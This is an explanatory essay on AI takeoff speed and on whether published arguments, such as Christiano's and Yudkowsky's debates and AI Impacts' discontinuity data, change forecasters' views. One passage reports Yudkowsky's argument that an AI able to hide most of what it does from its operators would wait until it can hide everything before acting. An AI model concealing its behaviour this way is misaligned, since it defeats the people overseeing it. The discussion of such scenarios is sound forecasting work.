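# Do published arguments change forecasters' and researchers' views on AI takeoff speed?

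## What takeoff speed means and what counts as revising a view on it

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Takeoff speed is how long that period lasts, though people often also use the phrase to mean whether progress is gradual or contains a sudden jump. Researchers, forecasters and bloggers have argued about this in public since 2008. Whether their arguments changed anyone's forecast is a narrower question than who is right, and answering it requires a record of exactly what people were forecasting and what they expected before they encountered the argument.

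Views on takeoff speed matter because people who expect gradual progress and people who expect a jump recommend different preparations. In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that if takeoff is fast, the danger will never look much more obvious than it does now. The people who already worry about it will then do most of the research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. If progress is gradual, versions of the same problems will appear first in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, and industry will work on them anyway, so he thinks people who worry early should look for work that industry will neglect. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a gradual path would leave governments years to adapt, while AI that automates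 AI research could compress years of progress into months or weeks.

### Arrival, duration and shape

Arguments about takeoff tend to run together when powerful AI arrives, how long the takeoff then lasts, and whether ability jumps along the way.

Timelines are forecasts of when a given level of AI will arrive. Even specialists use the word loosely. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events people may mean, including the first system with some stated capability, the point at which AI has taken over AI research, and the death of everyone. Duration is the calendar time between two levels of ability. Shape is how continuous progress is. Progress is continuous, or gradual, if each system is only somewhat better than the last, so that slightly weaker AI that already matters comes before very powerful AI. A discontinuity is a jump in ability far larger than the earlier trend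 would predict.

Each of these can vary independently of the others. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, suspects that many people who are relaxed about AI risk now combine very short timelines with a very slow takeoff, and calls this the hidden core of the disagreement (Cotra (2026), *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*). People who are very worried about AI risk have considered the same combination, and *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case for preferring it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI of roughly human level.) Progress can also be both continuous and fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI improves without sudden jumps but takes only about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value,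 to 100%, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

Duration depends heavily on which milestones mark the start and end of takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, measured takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence and called it slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures from the "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering, to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It puts the gap at 1.5 years if nobody slows down, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). On Bostrom's scale that is a moderate takeoff, and so is Davidson's.

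Cotra notes that people with the very shortest timelines tend to be forecasting a mild version of AGI, which puts the start of takeoff earlier and makes it look longer. A forecaster who adopts a stricter definition of AGI will therefore report later timelines and a faster takeoff without having changed any belief about the world. To avoid this, Cotra proposes measuring effects outside the computer. Once AI has automated all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, takeoff speed would be the number of years of progress, at the old human pace, that those fields make in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months, and centuries' worth of technology follows in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, machines must first automate the physical industries that AI depends on, and the transformation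 takes a few years. Cotra thinks many skeptics expect no takeoff at all.

### The output-doubling test

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and formerly led alignment work at OpenAI, proposed a test in 2018 that avoids defining human-level AI. Under this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete 4-year interval before the first 1-year interval in which it doubles. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* takes this to mean that the 4-year doubling must finish before the 1-year doubling begins.

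An economy that doubles in *n* years grows on average by 2^(1/*n*) − 1 a year, which is about 19% for four years and 100% for one year. At 3% a year, a normal rate for recent decades, doubling takes about 23 years. Growth need not be even. An economy that grows by 5%, 10%, 25% and 40% in successive years has doubled (1.05 × 1.10 × 1.25 × 1.40 ≈ 2.02), and if it later grows by 100% in a single year, the takeoff was slow by this definition. If growth stays at 5% a year and then jumps straight past 100%, the takeoff was fast.

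AI Impacts, a research group, used historical estimates of gross world product to check how often the world economy has broken the pattern. It looked for any doubling of output that was not preceded by a doubling that took at most four times as long. It found one apparent case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a second, less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The check is rough because the early figures are sparse and a note from May 2020 marks the group's spreadsheet as temporarily wrong.

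The test is useful because two people can give probabilities for it and mean the same thing, and the forecasting site Metaculus has put a version of it to its users. But it measures the economy, and AI ability could rise without a matching rise in output. In the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of a sudden takeoff, complained that talk of growth rates fails to capture his view. He mainly expected growth of about 5% a year until a superintelligence abruptly kills everyone, with no period of explosive growth in the statistics. He would accept the bet that no 4-year doubling comes before a 1-year doubling, provided that an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counts as the 1-year doubling.

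Part of the reason, Yudkowsky argued, was that people can already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the delay is bureaucratic, so an AI that did the design in an hour would change little. This is a weakness in the test as a measure of views. Someone might give the 4-year doubling a low probability because they expect a jump in AI ability, or because they expect ability to climb smoothly while regulators and slow-moving firms keep it from raising measured output. An argument about regulation could then change a person's answer without changing what they believe about AI.

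### The trouble with "slow"

Christiano framed the main disagreement as one about what happens before superintelligence. On the "slow" view, weaker AI has already transformed the world by then, and economic growth passes through 30% a year on its way from 3% to 3,000%. On the fast view, growth skips that intermediate stage. Slow takeoff is not slow in the ordinary sense, because if superintelligence arrives on the same date in both cases, the world changes faster in the years just before it on the slow view.

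Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous. The expected date of superintelligence is not fixed, because it depends on the same beliefs about how AI improves. People who hold the slow view usually expect AI's large effects to come later, counting from the present, even if they come earlier counting back from superintelligence. Both descriptions can be true, so "sooner" and "later" are ambiguous in a forecast unless the forecaster names the reference point.

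Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, took the complaint about vocabulary further in a 2024 post, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. Raemon had long assumed that "slow takeoff" meant more calendar time, but weakly expected a smooth takeoff to take less calendar time than a sharp one, because AI would contribute to AI development throughout a smooth takeoff, whereas in a sharp one nobody would seriously apply AI to AI research until near the end. Raemon proposed the terms "smooth" and "sharp", with "soft" and "hard" as acceptable substitutes, and warned that policymakers would otherwise take "slow" to mean they had plenty of time.

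The replies showed that a new pair of words would not settle what takeoff speed means. One commenter cared most about the time between the first AI capable of being transformatively useful and AI that is generally superhuman, which can be very short even on a smooth path. Suppose superintelligence needs 10^34 computing operations to train and early transformative AI needs 3 × 10^33. Both need so much computing that they would arrive late, but they might arrive only a year apart, so timelines would be long and takeoff would be smooth and short. Another commenter noted that some people use "slow" to mean more than ten years and others use it to mean more than six months, and preferred to name a start and an end point and give the time between them in numbers.

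A change in how someone describes takeoff speed doesn't necessarily show a change of mind. A person who called takeoff "fast" in 2015 and "slow" in 2020 may have revised a belief after reading Christiano, or may only have adopted his use of the word "slow".

### Attributing a revision to an argument

To show that an argument changed people's views, a researcher needs numerical estimates recorded before they encountered the argument, and the same people's answers to the same question afterwards. The researcher also needs a reason for the change, either stated by those people or, better, tested in an experiment.

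Shlegeris's essay is a sincere but incomplete report of a changed view. Shlegeris writes of having been "mostly persuaded of slow takeoffs" but gives no probability from before or after the change and doesn't name the argument responsible. Shlegeris adds that the old assumption of a fast takeoff kept shaping expectations of how AGI would arrive even after this change, so the stated view differed from the one used in practice.

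At the other extreme, a revision by the AI Futures Project in November 2026 is about as well documented as a change of forecast gets. In August, one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given a 50% chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive before 2029. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo and the rest of the team all thought it likely to arrive during 2027. The main reason they gave was a new measurement, an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. The revision was also to their timelines rather than to their views on takeoff speed.

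The reasons people give for revising a view still need careful interpretation. Mowshowitz complained that many of the people who revised their timelines after METR's report were correcting an earlier failure to update, since the companies had already been describing the same pace. If so, the report prompted the revision, but much of the case for it was older. A revision can also have several reasons. When Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 earlier in the year, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) listed a new version of a benchmark, results from new models, a faster estimated trend and a lower bar for what counts as enough ability. A view can change even when the forecast date barely moves. In August, after improving their model, the same forecasters reported only slightly shorter timelines but somewhat more confidence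 in them (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

An experiment deals with much of this by randomly assigning people to see the argument or not, so that the effects of news reaching both groups cancel out. Other kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. A panel survey returns to the same people, while a repeated cross-section draws a new sample from the same population each time. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together under agreed rules to find what would change their minds.

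| Kind of evidence | Number recorded beforehand | Same question afterwards | Same people | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remark that an essay was persuasive | Rarely | Rarely | Yes | Stated |
| Audience poll before and after a debate | Yes | Yes | Only if organizers match the answers | The whole event, seldom one argument |
| Average on an open forecasting site | Yes | Yes | Often not | Usually unknown |
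| Repeated cross-section survey | Yes | If the wording holds | No | Usually unknown |
| Panel survey | Yes | If the wording holds | Yes, minus dropouts | Only if the survey includes it |
| Adversarial collaboration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stated, and partly open to testing |
| Successive versions of a forecasting model | Yes | If the milestone holds | Usually | Stated, if the modelers explain their changes |
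| Randomized experiment | Usually | Yes | Yes | Tested |

### When the study measured something else

Several of the studies that come closest to meeting these conditions measured forecasts of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilization (exact definitions vary by study). Views on takeoff are only one of the things that affect such forecasts. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% if AI ability jumps and 10% if it rises gradually. An argument that lowers this person's probability of a jump from 80% to 20% lowers their overall forecast from 26% to 14%. For someone who puts the chance at 15% either way, the same change of mind about takeoff leaves the forecast at 15%.

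The second person is a realistic example. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that a slow takeoff seems more likely to end well overall, but is not unambiguously safer. A forecaster's risk estimate can therefore stay the same even if their view on takeoff changes, and it can fall because they came to think alignment is easier. Studies of risk forecasts can still show whether careful argument changes informed people's views on a closely related question. They are most informative when the researchers also recorded how much each person's risk forecast depends on takeoff.

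Timelines mislead in a similar way, partly because people mix them with takeoff in their reasoning. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalog of the chains of reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, lists under takeoff an optimistic argument from ten speakers. They argue that catastrophe is not imminent because progress is narrow and gradual and no path to superintelligence is in sight. This argument combines a claim about the shape of progress with a claim about timing.

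A single probability can also combine a view on timing with a view on takeoff speed. In the November 2026 podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, to an intelligence explosion (rapidly accelerating progress driven by AI improving AI) that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. A 20% forecast could come from a 25% chance that AI automates its own research in time and an 80% chance that an explosion follows quickly, or from 80% and 25% respectively. An argument about takeoff speed should move these two forecasters by very different amounts, because the first doubts the date and the second doubts the takeoff. Similarly, the 1-in-3 chance that Christiano gives to superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*)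 does not show whether he still expects a smooth path.

A forecaster's dates for two milestones are better evidence. If an argument leads the forecaster to predict both the automation of AI research and the arrival of broadly superhuman AI a year earlier, their timelines have shortened but the takeoff they expect is about as long as before. If they move only the later date, they have changed their mind about takeoff.

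## The case for gradual progress and the published rebuttals

The dispute over takeoff speed became public in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it in front of thousands of blog readers. Hanson expected an AI revolution to resemble the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, in which people improved many technologies over decades or centuries and each advance made others possible. Yudkowsky expected that once researchers built human-like AI, more computing power and the AI's own contributions would bring it to superintelligence in a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting. According to the Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Hanson expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains. Machine learning has progressed much faster than brain uploading, which makes his version of the gradual view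 less relevant. Paul Christiano became the main defender of a newer version.

### Two publications in February 2018

Christiano set out this version in the essay *Takeoff Speeds* on February 24, 2018. He argues that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one that would already transform the world. Investors make this likely. If it pays to raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it almost certainly paid to raise half as much, train one that could merely transform the world, and collect six months of enormous profits. Much of the essay goes through reasons to expect a jump. Christiano argues that each fits continuous, accelerating growth equally well, so even together they don't count against it. By Astral Codex Ten's account, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

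AI Impacts had published *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* the day before, and its lead researcher, Katja Grace (2018), wrote an accompanying blog post, *Will AI see sudden progress?* The article measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Jumps of more than about ten years seemed rare on measures that people want to improve, and the group had verified only around five. Anyone who expects a jump near AGI therefore needs a reason to think AGI differs from other technologies.

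AI Impacts reviews eleven such reasons in the article and finds none convincing, though it leaves the question open. One is that developers could easily copy a finished AGI, so there would suddenly be a huge number of them. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to many machines quickly, but on each machine it replaces a slightly worse one. Easy copying can make an existing jump larger, but it's hard to see how it could create one. For most of the eleven arguments, AI Impacts also lists evidence that would strengthen them, so critics could see what evidence to supply.

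Both publications put the burden of proof on people who expect a jump. Much of the later argument was about whether it belonged there.

### From short comments to a full reply

Yudkowsky first responded with a few remarks on Twitter. Rob Bensinger reposted them with a comment by Nate Soares as *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* (2018). All three worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organization most closely associated with fast takeoff. Yudkowsky wrote that Grace's article had raised the level of the debate a lot, but he found it hard to tell which of its arguments were based on average rates of technical progress and which simply grouped AI with other technologies and put a heavy burden of proof on anyone who objected.

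Soares objected to the word "discontinuity". He expected people to build AI systems in different ways, each with its own learning curve, and some of those curves to be extremely steep when a system first starts to work. He thought a new system might occasionally pass all of human knowledge in an afternoon. His example was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself several board games. Soares wrote that its designers had taken apart and rebuilt an earlier program, and that the new version learned much faster, though nobody claimed its ability jumped during training. Grace answered that by discontinuities she usually meant one system doing much better than a previous system, and that steep learning within one system mattered only if it produced that result. This cleared up a misunderstanding, since both were asking how far a new system could surpass earlier ones.

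No long rebuttal followed. In April 2019, 14 months after the two publications, a LessWrong reader asked where the rebuttals were and wrote that the longer none appeared, the less likely they thought it was that proponents of fast takeoff were right. Bensinger replied that MIRI hadn't had time, because its researchers were trying to spend as little time as possible on anything except technical work and their views on takeoff had many parts to explain. He asked readers not to take the silence as agreement with Christiano.

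The most developed answer in that discussion came from a commenter who was not confident that takeoff would be fast. They suggested that an AI just above some threshold of judgment might choose what to read on the internet so well that it kept getting better at learning, while an AI just below it would absorb good and bad ideas alike. They offered this as an intuition and called parts of it highly speculative.

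Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay section by section on September 14, 2021, in a chat that Christiano joined that evening, and the transcript came out in November. Anyone who adopted the gradual view in the years between the essay and this response had read a long case for it but no comparably long reply from the people it criticized. Yudkowsky doubted that a reply would have helped. He said he knew from experience that he could not talk people out of such arguments, even with much longer essays, and that new arguments kept appearing.

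His main complaint was about the burden of proof. He thought the essay treated smooth progress as the default without arguing for it, showed that each objection might fail, and then returned to the default as if that had established it. He asked what readers would think of an essay that did the reverse, assuming a fast takeoff and finding possible flaws in each argument for a slow one. This is a fair criticism of the essay's passage on the combined weight of the evidence, but less fair to the AI Impacts article, which based its default on a checkable claim about the history of technology.

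### Chimpanzees and humans

Only about seven million years of evolution separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees, yet only humans build spacecraft. Yudkowsky infers that a small change in a mind's design can produce an enormous change in its abilities. Astral Codex Ten adds that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase had dramatic consequences. Seven million years is 1.4% of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, and the same share of AI's history from 1955 to 2022 is about one year, though the blog calls this comparison forced.

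Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or building up a culture. A process can improve steadily at what it selects for while other traits change abruptly, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology could go unused for a long time. But AI developers will aim for usefulness and will take simple improvements as they find them. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that makes ever better products but forgets to have a sales department. When it opens one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions, but few companies that care about profit would make that mistake.

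AI Impacts made the same argument and also argued that humans may owe their success less to superior individual intelligence than to language and other ways of sharing innovations across a group. If so, the comparison provides little evidence about what happens when a single mind becomes slightly smarter.

In 2018 Yudkowsky wrote that hominids had quickly become good at science, and that he could not see how it answered this to say that evolution was not selecting for science. He gave a fuller argument in 2021, saying that chimpanzees are nearly useless because they are not general. Natural selection favored hominids who could chip stone axes and outwit each other, and the resulting brain could also design nuclear plants, although no ancestor had needed one. Because natural selection adds few genes at a time, he concluded that some small changes must improve ability in many fields at once.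 He accepted that the path would look at least somewhat different for developers who aim at generality, but he saw no reason to assume that it would include a long series of slightly less general systems that were still profitable.

Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* examines the argument in detail and expresses disappointment that such an influential argument had received so little engagement. Ngo asked whether simple changes to chimpanzees would have made them much better at accumulating culture, and whether humans will keep pursuing every simple but powerful change to their AIs. *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, a reply to Ngo, treats the first question as easy, since humans evolved and such changes must therefore have existed. It argues that the important question is whether AI developers would fail to find similar ones. Ngo's view shifted only slightly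 toward very fast takeoff.

Differences among people are harder for Christiano to explain. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that people of average intelligence have brains roughly the same size as the mathematician John von Neumann's but are much worse at developing technology. Christiano agreed that his reply was somewhat weaker here, because evolution came closer to selecting for technical aptitude in humans than in chimpanzees.

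Christiano answered the simplest form of the evolution analogy by pointing out that the speed at which evolution improved a trait it wasn't selecting for is a poor guide to how fast engineers will improve a trait they are paid to improve. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's narrower claim that a small change in design can bring very wide abilities. The two men disagreed about whether AI developers would find weaker versions of such a change first and make money from them for years, and neither showed from the biology who was right.

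### A missing insight

A second reason to expect a jump is that general intelligence may depend on an insight that nobody has had yet. Once someone had it, AI would go from barely working to working very well. The jump would be larger if developers already had far more computing power than the new method needed. Christiano replied that inventions have rarely developed this way and asked for the best historical examples. Yudkowsky's list included the Wright brothers, nuclear weapons and DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo.

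Yudkowsky argued that the Wright brothers' earlier machines were not planes that flew 80% slower. Christiano answered that airplanes had to become much better before they mattered, and that this was also why so few people were working on them in 1903. Later history partly supports both of them. Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the Wright Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles per hour, no faster than the record average for ocean liners a few years later. Planes then improved faster than ships but could not yet fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. When Alcock and Brown made the first nonstop crossing in 1919, their average speed was about four times that of the fastest regular liner. Steady improvement had produced a sudden jump in transatlantic speed because planes' speed did not count until they could fly far enough, but the jump came 16 years after the first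 flight.

Nuclear weapons support Yudkowsky's view better. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. Grace lists several features that may explain the jump: the weapons used a newly discovered source of energy, governments suddenly spent enormous sums on them, people realized late that they were possible, and a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. She also found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. In a discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one participant stressed that engineers also had to scale up production of uranium and plutonium, so physics alone did not make the weapons arrive suddenly. Another participant rejected such attempts to explain away historical jumps.

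AlphaGo is the closest of these examples to modern AI. Yudkowsky said it broke the trend in Go. Christiano replied that such jumps happen when a large laboratory takes over from individual programmers, and that this one was still more like a few years of progress. By DeepMind's own comparison, the first version of AlphaGo was 4 to 5 handicap stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, with about one stone coming from extra computing power. That comparison excludes the much stronger later versions.

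Christiano accepts that jumps happen but claims they become rare where many people have already spent heavily on the same goal, because those people have made the easy improvements. He expected the AI industry to have invested trillions of dollars by the time AI became dangerous. He also said his view would move toward Yudkowsky's if cumulative research spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

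Yudkowsky answered that money often goes to the wrong place. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a secret, a discoverable fact that few people know. He argued that Christiano was assuming AI will have no important secrets, so nobody could spend $1 billion on the path to AGI before others had spent $100 million on it. But most spending on travel had little to do with the Wright brothers, and most military research had little to do with the first nuclear reactor. Yudkowsky thought the decisive AI prototype could likewise come from work slightly outside the main focus of a trillion-dollar industry.

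An algorithm that turned an impossible calculation into an easy one would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's side. Christiano told one commenter that he knew of no such case with a significant economic effect, and that his view would probably change a lot if such cases were common. A reading group later suggested matrix multiplication, a basic operation in computing, and claimed that four insights could cut a calculation from a decade to a second. Someone pointed out in reply that Strassen's algorithm, the best-known shortcut, is slower than the textbook method for every matrix that computers of the 1970s could handle. The reply answered this example but not the general argument. The dispute over missing insights depends on whether a field's largest advances come from where most of the money is, and neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano offered a systematic count.

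### Historical trends and the choice of comparison

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until April 2020) collected data on how often technology jumps. Researchers gathered cases that looked sudden, chose measures such as the amount of cotton one person could gin in a day, and compared each new record with the earlier trend. For example, if a measure stands at 600 and rises by two units a year, and an invention takes it to 800 five years later, that is 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it was at least 100 years and robust if they judged that it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

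| What the search found | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends examined | 38 |
| Jumps of at least 10 years | 88 |
| Events behind those jumps | 63 |
| Large jumps | 39 |
| Large and robust jumps | 14 |
| Events behind the large and robust jumps | 10 |
| Trends with at least one large and robust jump | 12 (32%) |

The group had deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 32% is a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in similar technologies. Even so, Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common, and she became somewhat more open to the view she had argued against. Few people in the dispute have published a reason for changing their mind, and hers was evidence she had helped to collect.

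How common jumps seem depends on how one counts them. A trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any given year, but such jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in the trends. The 0.1% figure is relevant to whether AI will jump next year, while the 14% figure is closer to the disputed question of whether the last stretch of progress to powerful AI will come all at once. The 14% is probably too high because of how AI Impacts chose its cases, but it is hard to describe as negligible. The May 2020 version of AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) still called the base rate "extremely low".

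*A prior for technological discontinuities* found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. Its author also considered a case in which only a third of these met a stricter standard like the one AI Impacts used, which would leave 8%. The curve used to project past progress matters as much as the standard. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if one expects ship sizes to grow linearly or exponentially. But the sizes of British warships followed something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates toward infinity at a fixed date, and against that curve the same ship was only 11 to 13 years early. This complicates using the data to settle the argument about AI, since Christiano himself describes economic growth as hyperbolic.

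One pattern in the data supports the gradual view. Individual product features, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, had 4.6 jumps per trend, while all other measures had 0.7. Jumps were also less common in measures of a technology's main purpose than in measures of its secondary features. AI Impacts had given a theoretical reason to expect this. If guns became a hundred times more useful once bullets exceeded 500 meters per second, manufacturers would spend nearly a hundred times more to reach that speed. The new guns would be much better but also much more expensive, so bullet speed might jump without a jump in value for money.

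Yudkowsky objects that a smooth measure may hide the changes people care about. For example, the text-predicting models that led to GPT-3 roughly followed the existing trend on a standard test of how well a model predicts text. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that nobody had been able to tell in advance from a score on that test when the models would become useful for other tasks. Christiano said he was willing to predict gradual change in jobs, revenue or any other measure Yudkowsky cared to name, and was skeptical of an objection that came without one. This is a reasonable reply, but Yudkowsky had also given reasons why such measures might show nothing until it was too late. He argued that an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts. Its ability could therefore rise smoothly while its behavior changed abruptly.

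Astral Codex Ten describes much of this as "reference class tennis", in which one side compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, the other compares it with a nuclear bomb, and either can always find another comparison. A follow-up conversation in September 2021 clarified the disagreement. Bensinger argued that if people know they are building something like a new human mind, the record of steam engines and telescopes tells them almost nothing, just as a customer in a bookstore need not worry that most shops don't sell books. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah answered that if sudden large effects are rare in many fields, there may be a common reason nobody has identified, so it would be sensible to expect the pattern to continue. He started from about a 5% chance of such an effect and saw nothing about AI that should move him far from it. Evidence that general intelligence differs in kind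 from what neural networks do would matter to him, and he said something like this felt like a crux, a question whose answer would change his wider view. Bensinger thought the human brain was the obvious precedent, but Shah did not see why it was a different kind of thing from existing neural networks.

### Recursive self-improvement

Yudkowsky puts the most weight on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. In a 2013 paper he imagined minds that run a million times faster than human ones and do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. He argued that it would be strange to expect such minds to need the usual year and a half to design the next generation of computer chips. On this view, a trend that depends on the speed of human thought is a poor guide to progress once AI does the thinking.

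Christiano agreed that AI which improves AI will lead to runaway growth. But he argued that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it, and that progress will speed up slightly, then significantly, then radically. AI Impacts was more skeptical, noting that feedback loops are common and very rarely grow fast enough for long enough to dominate the world. It added that quantitative models showing very fast growth would strengthen the case.

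Yudkowsky answered Christiano with a comparison to a nuclear chain reaction. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction dies out if each split causes fewer than one further split on average, and grows if each causes more than one. Yudkowsky pointed out that an average of 0.999 and an average of 1.001 produce very different results. He argued that a mediocre self-improving AI could likewise fizzle out while a slightly better one improved explosively.

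Suppose the first round of AI self-improvement brings one unit of gain and each later round brings *k* times as much as the round before. After *n* rounds, the total gain is (1 − *k*^*n*)/(1 − *k*). This total can never exceed 1,000 if *k* is 0.999, but it grows without limit if *k* is 1.001. Even so, the totals in the two cases stay close for many rounds.

| Rounds | Total gain at 0.999 | Total gain at 1.001 |
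|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 1,717 |
| 5,000 | 993 | about 147,000 |
| 10,000 | just under 1,000 | about 21.9 million |

How sudden the difference looks depends on how long each round lasts. In a fission bomb a round takes roughly 10 nanoseconds, so 1,000 rounds take about 10 millionths of a second. If a round of AI improvement takes an hour, 1,000 rounds take about six weeks, and if it takes a month, they take 83 years. A larger factor would shorten the time. If *k* were 2, ten rounds would bring a total gain of 1,023, which would take less than a year even with monthly rounds. Yudkowsky is right that a small difference in design can decide whether growth eventually runs away, but the example doesn't show that this would happen quickly, which is what he and Christiano disagreed about.

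Yudkowsky also gave a reason to expect fast progress. Within the last 10,000 years, humans went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, and 10,000 years is an instant compared with the time evolution took to produce humans. He concluded that AI might go from mediocre to great at self-improvement in a month, or even an hour. Christiano replied that a new process overtakes an old one when it becomes about as fast. Cultural change overtook biological evolution this way, so AI should overtake human researchers when it improves AI about as fast as they do. At that point, AI might need roughly a year to double its impact. This reply is stronger than the remark about mediocre AI because it uses the present rate of progress to estimate how long a round of self-improvement would last.

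Christiano suggested in the conversation that after AI had doubled the speed of AI research, the next doubling might take six months, the one after that three months, and so on. If the times kept halving, they would add up to 12 months. He also accepted that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to the AI's ability, and then one day became willing.

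Astral Codex Ten questioned the nuclear comparison for another reason. Neutrons can escape or be absorbed, but an AI that keeps finding improvements doesn't lose the ones it has already made. Its progress might still stop because later improvements are harder to find. If a person who can rewrite their own brain needs a year to gain one IQ point, the second point might take longer because the easiest discovery has already been made, or less time because the person is now slightly smarter. An intelligence explosion requires the second effect to be stronger. The blog also suggested that AI would probably be able to do part of a researcher's job before it could do all of it, since interns in many laboratories do much of the work but still need a professor for the hardest problems.

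Yudkowsky and Christiano couldn't settle the question with data because they didn't agree on how to measure AI progress. Yudkowsky asked what the vertical axis of a progress graph would be. Christiano suggested measuring how much less computing power a given task needs each year, or how much better the results become for the same spending. Yudkowsky thought the first would be interesting but not obviously relevant to anything important. They spent much of the conversation looking for a prediction on which they differed, and months later made a small bet on a mathematics competition. Forecasters have since built models that estimate the size of feedback effects in AI progress.

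### Restatements since 2025

Steven Byrnes restated the case for a missing insight in *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* (2025), when large language models were far more capable than during the 2021 conversation. Byrnes looks for the insight in the algorithm of the brain's cortex. He also objects to the gradual view in general. Its defenders can say of any one ingredient that developers would already be using it if it were an easy source of great ability, so something else must be limiting progress. But Byrnes argues that they can't say this of every ingredient, because a smooth takeoff needs at least one bottleneck that is slow to remove, and that people who predict a smooth takeoff should be able to name that bottleneck.

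Byrnes's objection is better than Yudkowsky's complaint about defaults because it shows what defenders of the gradual view need to supply. AI Impacts had used the reasoning Byrnes criticizes when it argued that if more hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time they approached AGI. That explains why hardware might not cause a jump, but not what would hold progress back.

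One commenter on *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* doubts that the missing insight is in the cortex. The commenter thinks that the cortex and modern language models do roughly the same thing, which is to build a large predictive model of the world, and that language models mainly lack something like the brain's other regions. AGI would then probably be a language model with extra parts rather than a new kind of system. If this is right, developers in a heavily funded industry would be looking for those parts, and Christiano expects jumps to be rare in such industries. This would weaken Yudkowsky's suggestion of a prototype built outside the mainstream of AI development, although the parts might still make a large difference once someone found them.

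Another commenter estimated that going from a skilled human, about 2 standard deviations above the median person, to a strongly superhuman AI, at about 7.5, might take 30 to 300 times more computing power if developers adapted their methods properly at each level. In practice, the commenter expected each tenfold increase in computing power to add about 1.2 standard deviations around the point where AI matches the best humans. At that rate, gaining all 5.5 standard deviations would take about 4.6 tenfold increases, or roughly 38,000 times more computing power. A 30-fold increase might come quickly, but a 38,000-fold increase would require a great many new chips and power plants unless methods also became more efficient.

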